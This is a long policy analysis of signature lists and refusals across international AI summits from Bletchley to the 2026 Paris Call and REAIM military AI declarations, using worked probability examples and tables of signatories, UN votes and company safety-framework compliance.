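The government did not accept that it had damaged its standing. Asked whether it was worried about upsetting France, Downing Street said no. The next day another minister, Alex Norris, told Sky News that the government makes decisions "based on what's best for the British people" (LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* (2025)). Vallance gave a better answer in the Lords, where he pointed to Britain's AI testing body, newly renamed the AI Security Institute. It was reasonable to ask other governments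 to judge Britain by the institute instead, since running one takes more commitment than signing a declaration.

Several critics thought nobody should have signed the statement. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called on countries to refuse because the text was vague and unambitious. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Sky News that the promise to achieve safety through an open and inclusive process was "completely meaningless". On this view, a signature would have helped France present the loss of the Seoul promises as normal progress, while a refusal at least put the disagreement on record.

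I find this argument fairly persuasive as a defence of refusing, but less so as a defence of how Britain refused. A refusal on principle works as a signal only if others know what the principle is. Britain could have published the wording it wanted, or announced its decision before Vance spoke. It did neither, so people had to guess its reasons from an unhelpful sentence and from the fact that the United States had also refused.

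### Whether expectations changed

There is little direct evidence that the refusals changed what anyone expected. It comes from a few experts, some anonymous officials and forecasting questions written for other purposes.

In the month before the summit, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, treated American and Chinese engagement as one condition for success. The closest thing to a recorded change of mind is Ó hÉigeartaigh's article after the summit, in which he wrote that many people in AI safety, himself included, had "underestimated the speed and scale" of the political realignment. But he was reacting to the whole summit, including the French agenda and the investment announcements, so it is hard to say how much the missing signatures contributed.

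He thought the United States might still take part in AI governance. He argued that cooperation "realistically needs US buy-in", and that Washington would be more likely to support a narrow effort on security risks than another broad declaration.

Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering calling for an end to the summits and working through existing bodies, including the UN's scientific panel. If they meant it, their expectations of the summit series had changed. CSIS attributed this to the lack of tangible results, not to the refusals. Public statements were blander. Australia reaffirmed the need for a "multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach" in a statement quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

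Forecasters on Metaculus have estimated the chance that the United States and China will both be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. The following figures come from two saved copies of the question, the earlier cited as *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* and the later as *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024).

| Treaty by | Copy from before the summit | Copy from between January and July 2025 |
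| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 20% | 19% |
| 2035 | 30% | 30% |
| 2040 | 37% | 40% |

The numbers barely changed, but this is weak evidence that the Paris summit had no effect. The later copy could date from before the summit. The question also covers only a binding treaty between two particular countries, so the numbers would not reflect a change in what people expected of Britain, or of a looser project such as shared model testing.

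CamilleBerger's small play-money market, *Will the AI Safety summit in France of 2025 weaken AI Safety commitments*, was even less useful. It would resolve on whether the summit cancelled at least as many safety commitments as it added, regardless of signatures. It stood at 56 percent, with very little play money staked.

Even with better data, I would not expect the American refusal to have changed forecasts much, because so many people anticipated it. Suppose an observer gave Washington an 80 percent chance of refusing and a 30 percent chance of later joining a testing network. If a signature would have raised the chance of joining to 50 percent, the refusal should lower it only to 25 percent.

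The British refusal was probably more of a surprise. Suppose the same observer gave it a 10 percent chance and thought Britain 80 percent likely to join the network. If a signature would have raised that to 82 percent, the refusal should lower it to 62 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how the less powerful country's refusal could have been more informative. They assume that a refusal signaled less interest in joint testing. An observer who believed that Britain had refused because the text was too weak on security would have had little reason to lower the estimate.

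## Case record: New Delhi and the Paris Call, 2026

The United States and Britain signed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, a year after declining to sign the Paris statement. China, Russia and the European Union signed it too. The first reported total was 86 countries and two international organisations, and late additions soon brought it to 91 signatories. In November the French government took nearly the opposite approach with its Paris Call for AI safety and security, whose signatories make fairly demanding promises about the most capable models. An early official list included only six countries.

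An observer learns more from a refusal than from a signature when a text is easy to sign, as in the earlier example where 180 of 200 states signed, and more from a signature when the text is demanding. Suppose half of 100 states are committed to joint work on AI safety, and that ten of the committed states and two of the others sign a demanding text. Signing then raises the probability that a state is committed from 50 to 83 percent, while not signing lowers it only to 45 percent. Other governments should therefore learn more from a name on the Paris Call than from one on the New Delhi list, provided they know who signed the Call.

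### What the American signature meant in New Delhi

Other governments had to weigh the American signature against the speech in which Michael Kratsios, the White House official who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI.

Suppose the United States had at first seemed equally likely to accept or reject common international rules. The declaration required almost nothing, so a government open to such rules might have had a 98 percent chance of signing it, and a government opposed to them a 95 percent chance. A speech like Kratsios's would be much stronger evidence. A government open to common rules might have a 5 percent chance of giving it, and an opposed government an 80 percent chance. The signature alone would raise the estimated chance that the United States would accept common rules from 50 to just under 51 percent. The speech would lower it to about 6 percent, with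 or without the signature.

These figures are invented, and the speech should count for somewhat less as evidence because Kratsios was also addressing a domestic audience. But even if a government open to common rules had a 20 percent chance of giving such a speech, the estimate would still fall to about 20 percent, and the signature would again barely change it.

The speech gave less information about narrower projects. "Global governance" could mean a world regulator or a binding treaty, and a government that rejects both might still let its experts agree with foreign colleagues on how to test a model. Neither the signature nor the speech showed whether Washington would do that.

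The signature did help governments that would have to draft the next text, because it showed that Washington would accept one made up almost entirely of voluntary initiatives. Anyone planning a more demanding text had good reason to expect that the United States would not sign it.

The New Delhi text comes close to the "purely symbolic" efforts that Kratsios warned against, so the administration may have endorsed it mainly as a courtesy to India.

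### A problem for the British explanation

Britain's signature in New Delhi is harder to explain than America's. The New Delhi text is hardly stronger than the Paris statement on national security or global governance, the two British concerns the BBC reported in 2025. If the Paris statement was too weak for Britain to sign, the New Delhi text should have been too.

Britain may have signed because the American signature removed any awkwardness with Washington, which would fit the suspicion that Britain had been following the United States all along. British officials may instead have judged the New Delhi text by a lower standard because its main subject was the spread of AI's benefits, or they may have wanted to avoid a second quarrel with a host. In each case, signing made Britain's account of why it refused to sign in 2025 somewhat less convincing.

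Nine months later, the Paris Call offered Britain stronger wording to sign, which was a better test of that account.

### What signatories of the Paris Call promised

President Macron hosted the meeting behind the Call at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, reports that around 50 people took part, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, with many joining by video. The Dutch government has published the full text of the Call on its page *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The Call's main promises differ a good deal in how firm they are.

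| Subject | Who promised | What they promised | How others could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common evaluation | Governments, researchers and developers | To establish a shared framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks | With difficulty, since it has no deadline |
| Test results | All signatories | To publish findings that are not sensitive, in a standard format, and create a shared public repository | By looking for the repository, though the text does not define "sensitive" |
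| Shutdown | Developers | To put in place ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use | Only with access to the company's systems |
| Outside testing | Developers | To support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | With difficulty, because of the qualification |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | To offer secure, confidential channels for reporting systemic risks without retaliation | By asking whether the country has such a channel |
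| Incident reports | All signatories | To recognise the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" | Hardly at all |

The framework is meant to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the risk that people lose control of a model. The 2025 Paris statement left most of this out. The framework is much closer to what Britain said it had wanted.

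The promise on shutdown is unusual because it covers training and internal use. Outsiders rarely learn what a company does with a model before releasing it, so a public promise about this period could do the most to inform rivals' expectations of each other, but would also be the hardest for them to check.

Some of the other wording is much weaker. Developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration" (altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests) but promise nothing specific about it. Governments recognise the need for laws that settle who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders, but set no date for passing them.

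The incident-reporting passage is close to the accident register that Norway, Canada and Japan were considering in the earlier example. Norway and Canada have both signed the Call, but in that passage they agreed only that better reporting would be valuable and that a joint mechanism is worth exploring. Norway still can't infer from Canada's signature that Canada will send in its reports. It can infer even less about Japan, because official sources conflict on whether Japan signed.

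### Two official lists

The Canadian list is in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which went online on the afternoon of 9 November. The Dutch page followed late the next morning. The two lists differ in the countries, companies and civil society groups they name.

| List | Countries | Companies | Civil society groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
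| Prime Minister of Canada, 9 November | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Ten | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri |
| Government of the Netherlands, 10 November | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | Nine, without Sakana AI | None |

Three more countries may have joined overnight. The Canadian page described the statement as "open to new endorsements" and still being updated, and it was last changed on the evening of 9 November, before the Dutch page appeared. But the Dutch page gives 9 November as the date all nine countries signed, and late additions would not explain why a company disappeared from the list.

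The missing company, Sakana AI, is Japanese. An official could have confused the two Japanese names when copying the list, but this would not explain Britain or Sierra Leone. Someone may also have mistaken leaders who had joined the discussion for signatories, since the British and Japanese prime ministers were both on the call.

The evidence on Japan mostly suggests that it did not sign. The Jiji Press report *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) described Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's online appeal for international cooperation but did not mention signing. A day later, a photo caption in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026), published by the German-language Japan news site Sumikai, stated that Takaichi had not signed the final document. Sumikai may have relied on the shorter list, so the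 caption doesn't prove that the Dutch government was wrong.

The record contains no British equivalent of the Dutch page. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) recorded that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had thanked Macron, stressed the risks of AI and the need for international cooperation, and pointed to the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, but it didn't mention a declaration. Britain had been criticised for not signing the last Paris text, so it would have had an obvious reason to announce that it had signed this one. However, Downing Street published its account on 9 November, so Britain could have signed later that day or the next morning.

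The press kept using the shorter list. Anadolu repeated it from the Canadian announcement on 10 November, and Stanciuc still reported six countries that evening, more than nine hours after the Dutch page went online.

Two governments have therefore confirmed six countries. Britain and Sierra Leone are unconfirmed, and Japan is doubtful. The uncertainty about Britain and Japan matters because only two of the ten countries that supported joint testing at Bletchley, Canada and France, are among the confirmed six. Adding Britain and Japan would double that number, and each has a public institute that could do some of the testing.

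### What a doubtful list does to expectations

A signature can't become common knowledge if governments disagree about whether it exists. Suppose half the foreign ministries that follow AI read the Dutch page and the other half read the Canadian one. A ministry that had read the Dutch page and knew about both pages would put the chance that another ministry believed Britain had signed at only 50 percent. Even if Britain did sign, that is far below the 90 percent required by the less demanding version of common knowledge.

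This could also affect which countries join later. In the earlier six-state example, M was waiting for P to join. If P joined but M couldn't tell, M might keep waiting, and so would L, which needs M.

The doubt about Britain also prevents a useful test of why it refused to sign in 2025. If Britain signed the Call and the United States did not, Britain's claim that the 2025 statement was too weak on security would be much more credible, and the suspicion that it simply follows Washington would be less so. This evidence would be imperfect, because Burnham was not prime minister in 2025, but it would be the best available. If Britain had the chance to sign and chose not to, that might suggest the opposite.

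Some of the confusion comes from the names. The French presidency called the text the Paris Call, the Canadian government called it a joint declaration on the Paris Call, and the Dutch government called it the Paris Declaration. On 10 November, The National published *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026), which was about a separate French initiative. A reader could easily have concluded from the headline that the United Arab Emirates had signed the Call.

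Even the text differs between official copies. The Dutch and Élysée copies list "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification" as the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian copy leaves out verification. Canada published about an hour before France, so it may have used an earlier draft. The word "verification" appears in a passage about the day's discussions and adds no separate duty, but verification is how signatories would find out whether others were keeping their promises.

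The Élysée could have kept its list open without causing this much trouble by adding a dated note to its page, as Britain did for New Zealand on the Bletchley list. Other governments would then have known whether Japan was an original signatory, a late signatory or listed by mistake.

### Taking part without signing

The American position is clearer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the November meeting, but Stanciuc reported that the United States was not among the signatories. Given his presence, the United States could probably have signed, but it has not publicly explained why it didn't. Few governments can have expected it to sign after Kratsios's speech in New Delhi, so they learned little from the missing signature. They perhaps learned more from Bessent's participation, which suggested that the administration still wanted a place in discussions of AI security even when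 it didn't intend to join the resulting text. China had similarly attended the Seoul ministers' meeting without appearing on its list.

China, Google and Meta did not sign either. It is unclear whether they took part in the meeting, so not signing was not necessarily a refusal. Google was willing to sign other statements about AI. In early December, LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* listed it among the companies that had agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development" that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit focused on British-American relations, drafted them. A general dislike of signing statements therefore can't be Google's reason, but it may have preferred the wording of the principles or objected to something in the French process.

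France's record shows that a missing signature does not necessarily mean a lack of interest in AI governance. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, and France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later Macron hosted the Paris Call, whose text credits a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", apparently the September appeal, with helping to prepare the ground for cooperation.

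Signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, so the strength of their commitment depends partly on the standards of a government that has not signed. Other countries where they sell their products can also set standards, but would have more trouble supervising what happens in an American laboratory before release.

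### Whether the Call has teeth

Stanciuc reported the day after the meeting that the French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the Call lacked effective enforcement. Stanciuc also noted that the Call set no shared limits on risk. This is a serious gap, especially for the promise on shutdown. A developer that signs must be able to stop a model, but the text does not specify how dangerous the model must be before the developer has to stop it. A company could therefore install an excellent shutdown mechanism, never use it, and still keep its promise.

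In this respect the Call goes no further than the Seoul texts of 2024, which left each company to set its own limits. It refers to the Seoul commitments as groundwork but sets no common thresholds and no deadline for agreeing on them. It has no penalty for signatories that do nothing and no secretariat to report on their actions.

Macron made the case for the Call in a post on the evening of the meeting, before CeSIA's objection appeared in the press. He wrote that the participants had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. In the text itself, the signatories state that they aim to speed up work on these priorities, building on existing frameworks and networks. On this view, the Call gives governments and companies an agreed list of issues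 to work out together, and limits can be set later.

This is a reasonable defence of a first step, but it only partly answers the objection. Shared testing methods probably do have to come before shared limits, because governments can't agree on how much danger is too much until they measure it in the same way. But the signatories set no date for the first results, which makes it harder to believe that the limits will follow. Macron also wrote that the commitments came from everyone, which is hard to reconcile with the 20 names on the Canadian page or the 18 on the Dutch page. There were about 50 participants, although some were researchers and experts who may not have been asked to sign.

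AI safety groups disagreed about whether to support the Call. LawZero, the safety organisation led by Yoshua Bengio, signed it, as did SaferAI. They might well agree with CeSIA that the text is weak and still think a weak text on the right subject is better than none. In 2025, by contrast, the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Paris statement. The case for supporting the Call is stronger because some of its promises, such as the public repository and the whistleblower channels, are specific enough for a journalist to ask about in a year.

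### Geneva, June 2027

The next meeting in the main summit series will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. It is not yet clear whether governments will have a declaration to sign there.

Other governments are planning meetings where they could also seek agreement. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and 10 Downing Street has announced that AI will top the agenda, with work on international standards. Takaichi told the November meeting that Japan wants to host an AI summit soon. With several hosts drafting texts at once, governments may find it easier to sign the one that suits them and ignore the others. If a government doesn't sign in Geneva, that could mean only that it had put its effort elsewhere.

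If the Swiss hosts want a declaration, they will have to choose between wording close to New Delhi's and wording close to the Paris Call's. The New Delhi wording could bring back the United States and China, but their signatures would reveal little about what they plan to do. Fewer governments would probably sign a text like the Paris Call, but their signatures would reveal more, especially if the Paris signatories had published some of the test results they promised in the seven months after the Call.

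## Comparing signature lists across summits

The New Delhi Declaration initially listed 86 countries as signatories, three times as many as the Bletchley Declaration. The comparison is less meaningful because the two hosts asked different groups of governments to sign dissimilar texts. The table compares the number of countries on each list with the number that attended, excluding the European Union and other organisations. The last five rows cover Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a separate series of summits.

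| Summit | Countries attending | Countries on the list | Signing rate | Date of count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley | 28 | 28 | 100% | 1 November 2023 |
| Seoul, ministers | About 30 | 27 | About 90% | 22 May 2024 |
| Paris | More than 100 | 58 | Below 58% | 11 February 2025 |
| New Delhi | Unclear | 86, then 89 | Unclear | Late February 2026 |
| Paris Call | Unclear | 6, or 9 on the Dutch list | Unclear | 9–10 November 2026 |
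| REAIM, The Hague | More than 60 | 57 | Nearly all | 13 March 2023 |
| REAIM, Seoul | 96 | 61 | 64% | 10 September 2024 |
| REAIM, A Coruña | 85 | 35 | 41% | 5 February 2026 |
| REAIM, A Coruña | 85 | 40 | 47% | 26 February 2026 |
| REAIM, A Coruña | 85 | 45 | 53% | By July 2026 |

Velasco and colleagues write that Britain invited 27 countries and the EU to the first day at Bletchley, and that all of them agreed to the declaration. They also write that the Seoul summit brought together the same participants, which suggests that Brazil and Ireland, like China, attended the ministers' meeting without signing. If so, about 30 countries attended that meeting, including the 27 that signed.

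The Paris rate is much less certain, because some countries present may not have sent government officials. Before the summit, Velasco and colleagues expected more than 90 countries. If 90 governments attended, the rate would be 64 percent.

The number of signatories to the New Delhi declaration depends on the date of the count. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), from the consultancy DGA Group, reports 89 signatories. *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, on Sunil Abraham's website, reports 88 countries plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) reports more than 90 countries and organisations. The list was growing at the time, so all three figures may have been correct when written.

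### Why totals and rates both mislead

A host can change both the number of signatures and the signing rate by choosing which countries to invite. Suppose 40 of 100 countries would sign a declaration. A host who knows which ones can invite 28 of them and get a signing rate of 100 percent. A host who invites all 100 gets 40 signatures but a rate of only 40 percent. The first summit looks more united and the second more popular, even though the countries are equally willing to sign in both cases.

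Following the same countries from one summit to the next is more informative than comparing the lengths of the lists. Of the 28 Bletchley countries, 25 signed the ministers' statement in Seoul and 22 signed in Paris. The Paris list was twice as long as Bletchley's, but six of the original countries were missing, including the United Kingdom, which founded the series. Only three of the 28 (Canada, France and the Netherlands) are confirmed signatories of the Paris Call, but it is unclear how many of the others France asked to sign.

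A list also gives every country the same weight, however much it took part in the summit. China and the United States are both on the New Delhi list, although DGA Group described the Chinese presence there as limited and the American one as more visible.

### Inviting a few countries or all of them

In January 2025, Velasco and colleagues set out the trade-off between broad and selective invitations. A summit open to every country, like a UN meeting, has more legitimacy, and its decisions have influence in more countries. It is also harder to run, and the host may have to weaken the text to get everyone to agree. A smaller group can agree on more, but it may look like rich countries deciding for everyone else. Someone also has to choose the members, and there is no obvious line between countries that lead in AI and those that don't.

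They proposed splitting the summit into two tracks. A core group would deal with the most advanced AI, and a much wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public. Membership of the core group would depend on factors such as a country's AI capabilities, its talent and whether it has legal authority over leading developers. They suggested 15 countries, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates, plus the EU. The leading companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. If the summits kept producing political declarations, they recommended that governments concentrate on those from the core group.

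All 15 countries signed at Bletchley. All but China signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, and all but the United States and Britain signed in Paris. These three countries would be in the core group, so the most important signatures would have been missing even with a shorter guest list.

The signature lists would have been easier to interpret if the summits had had a fixed group of members who all received the text. A missing name would then have been a refusal, which China's absence from the Seoul list may not have been.

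In an update on 15 July 2026, Velasco and colleagues renewed the case for two tracks. Participation had grown in Paris and New Delhi, and they did not want this to come "at the expense of sustained work on frontier AI governance". They also called for technical meetings to complement the summits. Their argument is helped by the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is new since their first memo and would give countries outside a core group another place to be heard.

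New Delhi and the Paris Call look a little like the two tracks, since New Delhi was broad and the Paris Call was small and mostly about frontier models. But only three of the 15 proposed core countries are confirmed signatories of the Paris Call, and a small group is easy to assemble if it doesn't have to include the countries that matter most.

### The military AI summits

The AI summits have changed their subject and guest list so often that it's hard to tell how one country's refusal affects the others. This is easier to study in the REAIM summits, which have always been about military AI and whose latest text (REAIM, 2026) explicitly builds on the two before it. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series in The Hague in February 2023. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that the United States and China both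 endorsed the 2023 text. Of those two countries, only the United States endorsed the 2024 text, and neither endorsed the text from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

The 2023 count is the least certain. The Geneva security institute GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) gives 57 states, while Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* gives more than 60. The official list is headed "Endorsing Countries and Territories", so the inclusion of territories may explain some of the difference. TechSpot reported that everyone who attended except Israel signed, and that the hosts had not invited Russia.

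The 2024 figures are better. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives 61 supporters, and Lee reported in *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military* that 96 nations sent government representatives. This time China clearly refused. According to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), it sent a delegation and joined the ministers' discussion but chose not to support the text.

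The number of signatories rose from 57 to 61 when China dropped out, or stayed about the same if Reuters' count for 2023 is right, and fell only when the United States dropped out too. If countries take their lead from the great powers, the number should have fallen each time one of them left.

The signing rate fell from nearly all attending countries in The Hague in 2023 to 64 percent in Seoul, and then to 41 percent on the closing day in A Coruña. But attendance grew by about 35 countries between The Hague and Seoul, which could explain the entire first drop. If all the 2023 signatories except China signed again in Seoul, only about five of the newcomers signed, perhaps because they were less interested from the start. And with only three summits, chance alone would put the rates in descending order one time in six.

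The fall in signatories between 2024 and 2026 is harder to dismiss. Attendance dropped by 11, but even if that had removed 11 signatories, 50 would have remained. The first count in A Coruña was 35, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45. Excluding the United States, the text had 25 fewer supporters on closing day than the previous one, and 15 fewer by July.

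Most of the better-known middle powers that endorsed in 2024 are also on Spain's list, including Japan, France, Britain, Switzerland, Sweden, Pakistan, Ukraine, Australia and South Korea.

Ten countries joined after the closing day, when it was clear that neither the United States nor China had endorsed the text, so they can't have been waiting for either to sign first. They may just have needed approval at home, or they may have been waiting for enough smaller countries to sign, as a threshold model would allow.

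A threshold model could also explain why China's refusal in 2024 had so little effect on the number of signatories, if most of the other countries were waiting for the United States to sign. That is plausible for America's allies. But this explanation is needed only because the number didn't fall in 2024, so that result can't also count as evidence for it.

### Other reasons for the fall

Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported for Reuters that several delegates gave a different reason for the low count. They said that tension between the United States and Europe, and uncertainty about the future of that relationship, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. This is the most direct evidence available, since it comes from people who were there. It doesn't settle whether those countries were following the United States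 in refusing to sign or avoiding commitments of any kind until the relationship was clearer.

Spain's list gives this explanation some support. Eight of NATO's 32 members are missing: the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Poland and the Baltic states border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, so they had good reason not to annoy Washington. But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both signed. So did Denmark, which was in an open dispute with the United States over Greenland. Some of the eight may not have attended the summit.

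The summit was also delayed from the second half of 2025, and RSIS thinks that governments lost momentum in the meantime. But a delay of a few months does not obviously explain why the text lost so many supporters. The delay may have mattered mainly because it moved the summit into the weeks when fears that the United States would annex Greenland were highest, in which case it is part of the same explanation.

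The texts became more demanding. According to the Government of the Netherlands (2023), the countries in The Hague underlined the need to put responsible use of AI "higher on the political agenda", which is easy to accept. In 2026, signatories had to endorse 20 principles, including testing, training, clear chains of command and sharing information about national oversight. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

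The 2026 text was in one respect easier to sign than the 2024 text, which called it "especially crucial" to keep human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons (reproduced in The Readable's *Full statement*, 2024). RSIS notes that the 2026 text leaves this out and finds the omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on how they use their arsenals. If the nuclear passage was China's objection in 2024, removing it did not persuade China to sign again.

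By 2026, governments could also discuss military AI at the UN. The General Assembly first took up the subject in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Until then, only smaller groups outside the UN had discussed it. The UN held its own meeting on the subject in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). A government that preferred the UN could reasonably have not signed the A Coruña text and waited four months for that meeting.

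RSIS calls this explanation misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions and meant them to complement REAIM. Other countries may still have treated the UN as a substitute, whatever the sponsors intended. China had already recommended working through the UN in 2023. The explanation fits the United States poorly, because the United States also opposed the UN process.

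Military AI may also be a special case. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. Accepting limits becomes more dangerous when a rival army refuses them. In civil AI, a country that refuses to share accident reports makes an accident register less useful, but it doesn't threaten the countries that do share. If refusals spread, they should therefore spread more easily among military declarations than civil ones.

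### What countries did at the UN

The United States also changed its mind about military AI at the UN, and very few countries went with it.

| Vote on the military AI resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Committee, November 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | For |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | For |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 | Against |
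| General Assembly, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against |

The First Committee handles disarmament and votes on each text before the full Assembly does. In 2025, the American delegation said the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" to centralise control over AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) records that Israel, Burundi and Argentina voted in favour. A year later, Israel and Burundi voted against and Argentina abstained, according to the United Nations. So at most three of the other 158 states that voted in favour in 2024 followed the United States in withdrawing support, and they may have had their own reasons. China voted in favour in 2024, three months after refusing the REAIM text, and was not among the ten countries that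 opposed the 2025 resolution or abstained.

The two votes in 2025 provide limited evidence on whether US opposition reduces other governments' support. The resolution received 166 votes in committee in November and 167 in the Assembly in December, after every government had seen the United States vote against it. The evidence is limited because governments rarely change their position between the two votes, and many probably knew how the United States would vote before either one.

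Something similar happened a week after A Coruña, when the General Assembly approved a scientific panel on AI and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it (AP, 2026). Support for separate resolutions on autonomous weapons also stayed high. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) gives 161 votes in favour, and the same campaign counted 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026.

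Besides the United States, seven NATO members are missing from Spain's list. All seven voted for the military AI resolution in 2024, and none opposed it or abstained in December 2025, so their absence can't be part of a general habit of copying American positions on military AI.

Voting for the resolution was much easier than endorsing the REAIM text, which could explain the contrast. The resolution mainly arranged for countries to talk, while the REAIM text described how they should run their own armed forces. A vote can commit a country to very little. India voted for the 2025 resolution but is not on Spain's list. It also abstained on two of the resolution's paragraphs because it doesn't accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict (India's Permanent Mission to the UN, *India's Explanations of Vote*, 2025).

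Governments do withhold support at the UN when a resolution is more demanding. In December 2025, the Assembly also voted on a resolution demanding human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, which was 49 fewer votes in favor than the broader resolution received. The United States opposed both, so its position can't explain the difference. The resolution's content probably explains it, although every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained, and some of their allies may have followed them.

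The UN vote that most resembles a real split concerned civil AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a committee approved a draft on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after both the United States and the EU objected. Earlier texts had lost very little support when the United States objected without the EU. In this vote, EU members could account for up to 27 of the missing votes.

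### Following a refusal or reacting to the same event

If the countries closest to the United States were the most likely to drop out, that alone would not show that they were following it. Suppose 20 of the 60 other countries that endorsed in 2024 depend heavily on American protection, and 10 of those 20 dropped out in 2026, compared with 5 of the other 40. The dropout rates would be 50 percent and 12.5 percent. But countries that depend on the United States also have the most to fear from a quarrel between Washington and Europe, and they might have dropped out for that reason even if the United States had signed.

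Other kinds of evidence would do better:

- Dated decisions. A government that had settled on refusing before it had any reason to expect an American refusal can't have been following one. Such records sometimes exist. The EU's member states finished voting to endorse the Paris statement on 6 February 2025, four days before the American objections became public.
- A surprise. The American vote in November 2025 made the refusal in A Coruña fairly predictable, so governments had three months to adjust. An unexpected refusal late in the negotiations would be more useful, especially if some governments heard about it before they decided and others only afterwards.
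- A return. If the United States joined Spain's list while its relations with Europe were still bad, followers should join soon afterwards, and countries put off by the tension should stay away. If relations improved and the United States stayed off the list, the predictions would be reversed.
- Private records. Delegates could say whether they would have signed if the United States had, and diplomatic messages might show whether Washington had asked them not to. A country that gave in to a request like that would be responding to pressure, which it might have felt even if the refusal itself had never become public.

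## What signers and refusers did afterwards

Each company that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, so these are the easiest summit promises to check. When the summit opened on 10 February 2025, six of the original 16 signatories had fully kept their promises, four had partly kept them and six had fallen short. ITU took these figures from a tracker by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The Midas Project (2025) named Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral among the ten that had missed at least part of what they promised.

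xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft. It gave itself until 10 May to finish and missed that date as well, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*.

Four counts show what happened next: those in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

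| Date of count | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 10 February 2025 | Of the 16 original signatories, 6 complied fully, 4 partly, and 6 fell short |
| May 2025 | 12 companies had published a framework |
| November 2025 | 8 of the 20 signatories had not published one |
| December 2025 | 12 companies had published a framework |
| June 2026 | Of 7 signatories checked, 5 had published one |

The total did not change between May and December 2025, so companies that were three months late in May were generally still late in December. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories with nothing published: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, still had no published framework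 in June 2026.

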